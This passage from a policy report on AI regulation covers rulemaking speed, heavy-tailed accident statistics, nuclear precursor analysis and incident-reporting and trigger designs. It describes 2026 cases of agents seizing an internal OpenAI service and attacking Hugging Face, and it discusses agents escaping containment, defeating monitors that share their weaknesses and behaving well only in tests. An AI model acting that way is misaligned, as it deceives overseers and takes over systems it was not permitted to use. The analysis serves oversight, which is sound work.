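| OSHA standards with a legal timetable | 55 | 8 | 13 |
| OSHA average | 93 | 13 | 22 |
| Train control, law to completion | 146 | 21 | 34 |

Twelve doublings would turn a one-hour horizon into about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. Nineteen and a half doublings would turn it into roughly 370 years of work, a figure so large that the calculation should not be treated as a forecast. It shows only that a rule based on what AI agents could do when drafting began might be badly out of date by the time it took effect. At the faster pace, the horizon would nearly double even in the 120 days between OpenAI's disclosure and California's recommendations.

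#### How far to trust the measure

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also find that progress is getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although some errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a 10% error in the seven-month doubling time, a seven-year rulemaking would span about 11 or 13 doublings instead of 12.

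However, two doublings may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those gaps are a little over five doublings, so if AI's ability at real work improved at the same rate as its benchmark performance, it would be about two or three years behind. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew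 much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, real-world ability would double far fewer times during a seven-year rulemaking.

The mismatch also depends on what a rule says. A list of dangerous abilities to test for, or a threshold based on the computing power used in training, could soon be obsolete. A requirement to keep logs of what agents do would probably last longer.

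### Faster tools and the cost of haste

Regulators can act before a new rule exists. Recalls of automated cars have followed within months of an investigation, and OSHA can use a general law that employers must protect workers from recognised hazards. It did so against Walmart in 2009, after a holiday crowd had trampled a worker to death, even though no standard covered crowds. But GAO found that this approach takes a lot of staff time and works badly for emerging hazards, because OSHA has to prove that the industry recognises the danger. This approach would have the same weakness with a new kind of AI failure.

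Warnings can also lead companies to act voluntarily. After investigators linked diacetyl, a flavouring used in microwave popcorn, to severe lung disease, manufacturers improved ventilation and used less diacetyl. OSHA published advice instead of an emergency rule. Some manufacturers switched to other ingredients, and growing evidence later suggested that other flavourings were dangerous too.

OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual consultation, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five. In the last of these cases, OSHA estimated that a temporary limit on asbestos would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the projections too uncertain to justify skipping public comment. OSHA did not try again until the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme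 Court blocked its emergency rule on vaccination and testing at large employers, about ten weeks after OSHA issued it.

The mine safety regulator, MSHA, has had more success. GAO reported that it had issued five emergency standards since 1987, with no legal challenges. One, on controlling coal dust, came less than six months after the Upper Big Branch explosion. Courts apply an easier test to MSHA's rules than to OSHA's, and MSHA's inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so it starts with better knowledge of the industry. For AI, the EU's AI Office can already request a model's withdrawal in serious cases, while California's shutdown power is still a proposal.

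Slow procedures also protect against bad rules. Supporters told GAO that OSHA's process is deliberately cautious in order to weigh protection for workers against the burden on employers. The train control mandate shows why that matters, because Congress had already required the system when the Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that it would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The agency could adjust the details but not reject the requirement.

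OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months. The agency saved time by setting or updating limits for more than 400 air contaminants in one rule, but a court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again, and many of OSHA's limits remained decades out of date.

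## Nuclear power and rare catastrophes: what small incidents can reveal

Nearly all the rules that were adopted quickly in the past century followed a disaster. A regulator that could estimate the chance of a disaster from smaller incidents would not have to wait for one. Nuclear power is a good test of this, because severe accidents are rare and operators have to report much smaller faults. Some researchers extrapolate from the cost of past accidents, while others calculate how close each fault came to damaging a reactor.

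### Heavy tails and the trouble with averages

The tallest person in a town has almost no effect on the average height. Losses from accidents often behave differently. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme events make up much or most of the total. The standard formula for such a pattern is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

The left side is the chance that an event is larger than x. The smallest size the formula covers is x_min, and α (alpha) sets how quickly larger events become rarer. A lower α means a heavier tail.

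| Size of event | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times the minimum | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3.5 |
| More than 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 13 |
| More than 1,000 times | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 45 |

Suppose α is 1 and the smallest incident costs $1 million. In a typical set of 100 incidents, half cost less than $2 million, while the three largest cost about $100 million, $50 million and $33 million. The total is about $520 million, so the average is $5.2 million and the largest incident accounts for a fifth of the total.

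Then the 101st incident costs $1 billion, almost twice as much as all the others together. The average jumps to $15 million, although the underlying danger hasn't changed. The chance of seeing an incident that large among the first 100 was only about 10%, so about nine in ten regulators would have had a record without one and an average that was far too low.

When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses must have some maximum, so their average is finite, but it depends heavily on that maximum, which nobody can learn from a record of small incidents.

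### What a clean record proves

A record with no disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a disaster has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without a disaster, or about 3% after a hundred.

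Under international guidelines, new reactors should suffer core damage, meaning serious damage to the nuclear fuel, no more than once in 100,000 years of operation. To show from their operating record alone that reactors meet this target, operators would need 300,000 years of reactor operation without core damage. The roughly 390 reactors now running would take more than 750 years to reach that total.

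*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The count is open to dispute because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and treating them as a single event lowers the rate to one per 5,000 reactor-years. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting) also discusses whether accidents at one site are statistically independent.

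### Extrapolating from the cost of nuclear accidents

Five meltdowns are too few to support much analysis, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette added smaller accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They searched published sources for events at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel plants, and estimated the cost of each. According to the paper's 2015 preprint, these costs include property damage, clean-up, evacuation and fines, plus $6 million for each death.

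The researchers found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s, settling at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million to $77 million. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent α between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. In a related paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), the ten costliest events account for about 94% of all costs.

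From these figures they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. Fukushima cost about $166 billion, or 8,300 times the $20 million minimum. If α is 0.5, one accident in 91 is at least that large, and if α is 0.6, one in 225. At one accident a year, the chance of such an accident reaches 50% after 63 years in the first case and 156 in the second. A difference of 0.1 in α, which a small data set can hardly rule out, accounts for roughly the whole range.

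#### How missing reports change the tail

The researchers fitted the tail only to accidents above $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported, which can distort the estimate of α. That estimate is usually the number of events divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their losses, with each loss expressed as a multiple of the minimum. In an invented example, five incidents costing 1.1, 1.4, 2, 3.3 and 10 times the minimum give an α of 1.08. If nobody reports the two smallest, the estimate drops to 0.72. The estimated chance that an incident will exceed 1,000 times the minimum then rises from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 145, though the actual danger is the same.

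Better reporting could have the opposite effect. According to the preprint, the median may have been lower after 1979 partly because more small events were reported, not only because plants became safer.

#### Accidents that outgrow the pattern

Extrapolating from small accidents to large ones works only if the large ones are bigger versions of the small. When the researchers measured accidents by radiation released instead of cost, the four worst (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a 1957 explosion in the Soviet Union) formed a cluster well above the line fitted to the rest. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that, beyond a certain point, one failure sets off others until operators lose control. If so, a curve fitted to small accidents will underestimate the size of the largest.

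The evidence for this comes from only 15 releases. The evidence for costs was weaker, and the preprint's tests fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, meaning outliers too extreme to fit the distribution of smaller accidents, but notes that the shape of the data weakens some of its tests.

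#### Objections

Some nuclear experts reject this approach, arguing that every reactor is different and that the industry changes its equipment and training after each accident, so past accidents can't be used to predict the next one. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers also find stable patterns among firms that learn from their losses. That is a fair defence of studying the fleet as a whole, but it doesn't show that the pattern held after the Fukushima reforms, which the study leaves out.

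The preprint gave a different estimate, a 50% chance of another Fukushima within 50 years, which is a shorter period than any in the published range. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), a newsletter summary, gives a standard error of about 50% for the forecasts. Expected losses depend even more on assumptions. They are about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher.

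### Data breaches and the opposite trend

Data breaches have a similarly heavy tail. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) put α at about 0.57 for the start of 2007, close to the nuclear figure. Costly nuclear accidents became rarer, but Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found that hacks of US organisations were becoming more frequent and larger.

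A 2016 study by Wheatley and others found that the tail of breach sizes was growing heavier, while Edwards and others argued in the same year that it was not. The 2019 paper treats hacks separately from accidental disclosures, which can reveal a worsening problem in one group that an average over all breaches could hide.

In mid-2018 the researchers predicted that hackers would take about 500 million records in the United States over the rest of the year, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, which would have doubled the historical total. The result was close to 500 million. This supports the middle of the forecast but hardly tests the 5% estimate, which implied a 95% chance that the number would not exceed 7 billion.

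*Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) notes that part of the apparent rise in hacking may reflect more openness about it.

### How close did each fault come?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a different method to get more information from each small event. It analyzes precursors, which are faults or events that did not damage a reactor core but could have if other things had also gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts take what failed as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if the resulting chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

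When a part breaks, analysts estimate how much the failure raised the risk while the part was out of order. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, they may have to assume that it had not worked since its last successful test. Analysts therefore treat a fault as more serious the longer it goes undetected.

#### A worked example

On August 10, 2020, a storm with winds above 100 mph cut off all outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, two emergency diesel generators supplied electricity, and operators restored outside power to the plant's safety systems about 25 hours later. The storm did only minor damage to the reactor building.

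The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) identifies the most likely route from there to core damage. This table shows the real steps with invented probabilities.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| The storm cuts off outside power | 1, because it happened |
| Both emergency generators fail | 0.005 |
| Two backup cooling systems fail | 0.1 |
| Nobody restores power within 30 minutes | 0.6 |

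1 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0003

This gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of core damage. The NRC added up all the possible routes to core damage and reached 8 in 10,000, with this one contributing about 35%. If core damage costs society $100 billion on average, a rough figure from Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, multiplying that by the total probability gives an expected loss of about $80 million for an event that hurt nobody.

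Each probability must account for the earlier failures. If the generators failed independently, each with a 3% chance, both would fail less than once in 1,000 times. But the storm also washed debris into the generators' cooling water, completely clogging one strainer and partly blocking the other, so a single cause could have disabled both generators. Operators bypassed the clogged strainer in time.

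The calculation also shows which barriers matter most. Without the plant's portable emergency equipment, which the US industry introduced after Fukushima, the risk would have been about ten times higher.

#### What the programme has found

Plants sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024, according to the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Initial screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection because the plant had not reported the event.

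The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them carried about 65% of the combined risk, so risk can be concentrated in a few events even among near misses. A regulator who looked only at the total would have missed this concentration, as well as patterns in particular types of precursor. For example, precursors involving emergency generators numbered 16 in the latest three years, equal to the highest figure in the programme's history.

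Adding up the probabilities and dividing by years of operation gives an estimate of how often core damage can be expected. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues did this for American reactors and found that the risk fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They put the later risk below one in 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as low as one in 100,000, similar to the industry's own figures.

This result is much more reassuring than the study of accident costs, although Wheatley and Sornette worked on both. The two results don't directly conflict, since one concerns the frequency of core damage at American plants and the other the cost of accidents worldwide. The reassuring paper has an author who worked at a nuclear plant in Switzerland, but a more important reservation is that its method covers only the routes to disaster that someone has put in the model. According to the same paper, the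 NRC's models had failed to capture 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

Researchers have since built larger collections. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes 1,250 events that experts have broken down by cause and sequence of failures. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) found that precursors follow a Pareto pattern, except for "dragon kings" at the top that are more extreme than the pattern predicts. They attributed 95% of the risk to external factors.

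### The warning before Three Mile Island

The NRC set up its precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident, which had a very close precursor. On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the water supply to a steam generator. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open and let cooling water escape.

The operators' instruments were misleading. Pressure was falling, but the water level in one tank was rising, which suggested that the system had too much water. According to BTW Media, the operators interrupted the emergency water supply before they found the open valve and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged.

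Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed clearer instructions for this situation, but the warning got lost inside the company. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, and the company had not told its customers.

On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, with the reactor near full power. The operators saw the same misleading water level and cut back the emergency water supply. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half of the core melted.

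A precursor score alone might not have helped. The NRC later rated the Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor. At least eight other events in the 18 months between the two incidents received higher ratings, including one at Rancho Seco in California rated at three in ten. An official working down the list by score would have reached Davis-Besse late. The description of how trained operators had misread their instruments was the valuable information, and it needed to reach people who might face the same readings.

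The NRC handled the Duane Arnold storm better. It finished its analysis within seven months, held a public webinar with the industry and sent plants a notice (NRC, 2021) identifying the generators and backup cooling systems whose possible failure accounted for most of the risk.

### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City explosion

In workplace safety, a much simpler theory connects small events to large ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing enough of the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top in proportion.

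Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records. More importantly, a ratio between two kinds of event does not mean they have the same causes. A factory might have 300 slips and three gas leaks a year. If better flooring prevents half the slips, total incidents fall from 303 to 153, but the chance of an explosion stays the same.

The investigators who found missing injury reports at Network Rail also relied on a ratio. Their use of it was easier to defend because they compared injuries from the same kind of track work, and they were trying to detect missing reports rather than predict a disaster.

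BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a low rate of personal injuries leading up to March 23, 2005, and managers treated this as a sign that the refinery was safe. That day, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into a drum that vented straight into the open air, and the vapour exploded. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, lists 15 deaths and 180 injuries. Everyone who died was in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

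OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates had also drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes, according to the board's Don Holmstrom, whom Oil & Gas Journal quotes in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents, OSHA had carried out only one planned inspection of its systems for preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, in 1998.

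Between 1994 and 2004, a vent drum at the refinery released flammable vapour at least eight times without a disaster. Those releases needed only a spark to explode as the 2005 release did, so a precursor analysis would have given them far more weight than any number of cuts and sprains.

### Which AI risks could use precursor analysis

Precursor analysis works for reactors because engineers know how a core melts and can list the equipment that prevents it. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the causes and safeguards are known for several AI risks.

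| Risk | Is the path to disaster known? | Are the barriers known? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into outside computer systems | Mostly | Mostly: isolation, access controls, monitoring and the target's defences |
| A developer loses control of an agent | The early steps are known, the later ones are not | Partly |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | In outline | Partly, but most attempts would happen out of the developer's sight |
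| Many AI systems interact and disrupt a market or a power grid | Hardly | Hardly |
| People gradually come to depend on unreliable systems | No | No |

Cyber intrusion is the closest match. When OpenAI's agents took control of an internal software service in July 2026, an analyst could have taken the takeover as given and asked how likely the agents were to reach the internet again, avoid OpenAI's monitoring and get past an outside firm's defences. In the attack on Hugging Face days later, Hugging Face's own monitoring was the barrier that worked. Developers now have enough cases of this kind to roughly estimate the likelihood of each step.

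Like a nuclear accident, loss of control would start with a smaller failure, because an agent has to escape its test environment before it can do anything worse outside. But no one has observed the later steps, such as an agent keeping itself running for months against its developer's wishes. Any probability for those steps would be an expert's guess, and an estimate of the overall risk could be no more reliable than that guess.

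Multiplying probabilities is also riskier for AI than for reactors. An agent that fails to get past one control may try another, which water in a reactor cannot do. Agents can also share what they find, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, so one agent's discovery could be used to defeat the same barrier hundreds of times. If a company uses a copy of the same model to monitor its agents, one weakness might cause both the agent's training and the monitor to fail, much as debris threatened both generators at Duane Arnold.

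Researchers do not need this method for AI harms that are frequent enough to count directly, such as chatbots' harmful replies to people in distress. Public AI incident databases are a poor basis for fitting a Pareto curve, because they miss small incidents, and that would make the tail look heavier than it is.

#### When the model changes

If a developer runs an agent 30,000 times without an escape, the true escape rate could still be one in 10,000 runs, by the rule of three. At that rate, if customers ran the agent a million times a day, there would be about 100 escapes a day. This calculation assumes that the test runs were independent and resembled real use. Thirty thousand versions of one exercise may provide much weaker evidence.

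The result also applies only to the model the developer tested. For the next model, the developer has to restart the count from zero unless it can show that the two behave alike. Reactors change more slowly. The warning from Davis-Besse was still valid at Three Mile Island 18 months later because the valves, instruments and training had stayed much the same. At METR's faster estimate of a doubling every 4.3 months, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double about four times in 18 months. A barrier that stopped nearly every attempt by the old agent might therefore stop few attempts by the new one.

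Unlike nuclear operators, who cannot repeat an accident on a working reactor, AI developers can recreate an old near miss with each new model and measure again how often each barrier holds. This would keep estimates for known paths to an accident up to date, provided the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in real use. It would not reveal paths that earlier models were unable to take.

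## Should rules wait for incidents?

Analysts can estimate some AI risks from smaller incidents, but nobody understands how other risks would lead to disaster well enough to estimate them. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI under this uncertainty. Nearly all of them want more evidence, but they disagree about what a government should do in the meantime.

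### The case for building evidence first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach behind SB 53 in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices. In return, companies disclose the evidence behind those practices and government bodies check it. What officials learn then shapes the next law. This reasoning has three premises:

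1. Nobody knows yet which restrictions would work, and a bad law is hard to remove.
2. Useful evidence will appear before the worst harm does.
3. Legislators will act on the evidence in time.

The Carnegie team accepts that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It wants California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

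Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect enough time for this. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but that its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change, which will be slower. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. They call for serious reform of institutions and for regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, as an early warning.

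Others favour more restraint. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

### The case against waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much proof can prevent governments from obtaining it. The paper responds partly to Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". It also criticises a 2024 article in which Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments.

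One argument against waiting is that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, so they know more about language models' openly hostile statements than about subtler biases. And a danger that has never materialised leaves no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

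Industries can exploit this uncertainty. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, as supporters of evidence-based policy also acknowledge.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them keep records. Substantive regulation limits what they may do with their systems. For food, requiring a nutrition label is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. Limited understanding can sometimes justify delaying a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing information and impose a fairly small burden if they turn out to be unnecessary.

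A different argument concerns irreversible harm. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders that advanced AI poses catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. They want the government to set binding safety standards, because without them transparency "will continue to fall short". The British parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps that regulation should fill. Publishing a model's weights is an example, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

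This argument holds only if the harm is likely enough to matter, could occur before smaller incidents give useful warning, and would be less likely under the proposed rule.

### How the two sides answer each other

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the likelihood of harm from AI that matches people at most tasks. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, says that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions." A rule based on a bad estimate could cost a great deal and miss the real danger.

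The usual reply to the case for waiting is that missing data can't show that rules are unnecessary either. A record without disasters is little evidence about the risk of rare ones, and a government that waits is still making a policy choice.

The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of the idea that people and organisations set the pace. That idea fits harms that spread as hospitals, banks and schools adopt AI. It fits less well when an agent breaks into a company's systems, since the victim need not have adopted AI. But Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intruders, which supports the case for resilience.

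AI companies may fear that their reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but only if the information persuades policymakers. They think a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

Both sides therefore support reporting duties. Casper and colleagues list incident reporting among 15 process rules, and Bommasani also called for it in the 2024 article, though without giving regulators a particular role. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the EU was the only one of seven major jurisdictions to have enacted a reporting duty. By November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. Their count includes China's requirement to report illegal content.

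The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules, and in particular about who decides when there is enough evidence for one.

### Making reports more useful

Reports can help settle that disagreement only if they contain what legislators need. Wei and Heim suggest designing a reporting system to fit its purpose. Their framework covers the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the sender's identity and what happens after a report is made. The table applies most of this framework to two goals, following patterns Wei and Heim found in nine US industries.

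| Design choice | To learn how to prevent failures | To hold companies to account |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Companies and their staff | Companies, users and victims |
| Recipient | An agency that cannot punish | A regulator |
| Closeness to harm | Near misses as well as harm | Mainly severe harm |
| Compulsion | Often voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Sender's identity | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator |
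| Next step | Sharing lessons | Audits and penalties |

SB 53 mixes the two columns. Its supporters want to learn from incidents, but its threshold mainly covers severe harm.

The type of incident affects how widely an agency should share a report. Details of a safety failure help other developers avoid it, while details of a security weakness can also help attackers.

#### Which events to include

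Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody suffers harm. More generally, they would ask for reports of whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking. An agency with rulemaking power could stop requiring reports of a type of event once it understood it well.

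To keep the reporting burden down, they suggest letting a company dealing with an emergency send a short notice and give the details later. It could describe less urgent events in periodic summaries. The law should also set a minimum standard for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what an assessment finds has a reason not to look very hard.

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, as well as reports of near misses. It also wants the law to specify which records developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it could not trace the agent involved to its developer.

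The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early signals. It warns that a broad duty to report could discourage companies from sharing them. This concern is reasonable if every report brings paperwork or a risk of punishment, though legal protection of the kind GovAI proposes could reduce it. But a purely voluntary system lets each company decide what outsiders learn, as most did in 2026.

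#### When to involve other countries

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event would call for immediate escalation, even before anyone could confirm harm:

- a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone extracts a model's weights
- a developer loses control of a model.

This idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but never find out what that person did next, so waiting for confirmed harm could take too long.

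The other criteria cover AI's causal role, exclusions such as military use, incidents with a shared cause, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. When the researchers applied all eight to ten cases, five warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no international response.

Some harms don't involve a single event that a company could report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors, and a separate incident report for each person would be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which expect some losses from fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI company could likewise report an abnormal rise in the share of users at risk. Companies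 would first have to agree on what to measure.

#### Agents outside the leading labs

All these proposals would miss many incidents if they applied only to the developers of frontier models. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's agent system Muse quickly reached more than four million users after its release in September 2026. They propose reporting duties along the whole supply chain, which would also cover the companies that adapt or run such agents.

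Small companies may not know about a reporting duty or keep the logs they need to comply with it. Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would probably help these companies most.

### Triggers other than incidents

A trigger is a finding or event that people agree in advance will start a stricter rule or a review. An incident can be a trigger, but so can a test result, such as a model completing a difficult cyberattack without help. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

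Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that companies help define what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would prepare a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. The company would have 24 hours after discovering the incident to notify a government agency, which could investigate and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

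This definition can adapt as models change, but a company that made vaguer claims would have less to report, so the agency would need to check the claims. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so it might have missed the Hugging Face breach. However, Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use.

Legislators can also give an agency a power or duty that takes effect when it makes a particular finding. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. Congress does not have to vote again, but the agency still has to make the finding. For greenhouse gases, the EPA took more than two and a half years to make it after a Supreme Court decision forced it to address the question.

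### A worked example of a trigger

Suppose legislators want to stop AI agents from escaping their test networks, but do not think most models are dangerous enough to restrict. They could pass the following rule before they know which models are dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the trigger | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An outside auditor runs 1,000 containment tests on each new model and counts escapes, in which an agent takes control of a system it had no permission to use |
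| Threshold | Five escapes in the auditor's tests, or one confirmed escape elsewhere |
| Deadline | The developer reports within 3 days, and the regulator has another 30 days to decide what to do |
| Default action | If the regulator makes no decision, the developer must stop running the model as an agent until it passes a new test |

The default action matters because agencies often miss deadlines, as CISA has with its cyber incident rule. With this default, a missed deadline would lead to a restriction instead of further delay.

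#### Firing by mistake

By chance, a model with an acceptable escape rate could cross the threshold, or a dangerous one could stay below it. Suppose escapes in 2 of every 1,000 runs are acceptable, but 8 are dangerous. If the runs are independent, the probability of each error depends on where the threshold is set.

| Escapes needed in 1,000 tests | Chance of stopping an acceptable model | Chance of missing a dangerous model |
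|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 45% |

With a threshold of five escapes and 20 acceptable models a year, the regulator should expect about one false alarm a year. Raising the threshold to eight would nearly eliminate false alarms, but almost half of the dangerous models would pass. More testing would reduce both error rates, to below 0.5% with 4,000 runs and a threshold of 17 escapes.

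These figures also assume that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a common training method, can give models an incentive to mislead testers, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. If a model behaved well only during tests, extra test runs would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

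#### Firing too late

The takeover of an internal service that OpenAI discovered on July 5 would count as an escape under this rule. If OpenAI and the regulator had used all the time available, the default restriction would have started on August 7, almost four weeks after the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

A better version would stop the model as soon as the developer discovered the escape and let the regulator lift the restriction later. OpenAI would then have needed permission to resume its hacking tests with the same agents on July 7. But every false alarm would immediately interrupt a developer's work, and developers would have a stronger reason to argue that an event was not an escape.

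### What the bills in Congress would do

The three main AI bills in the US Congress would let the government act on test results, without waiting for an incident. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Their main differences are:

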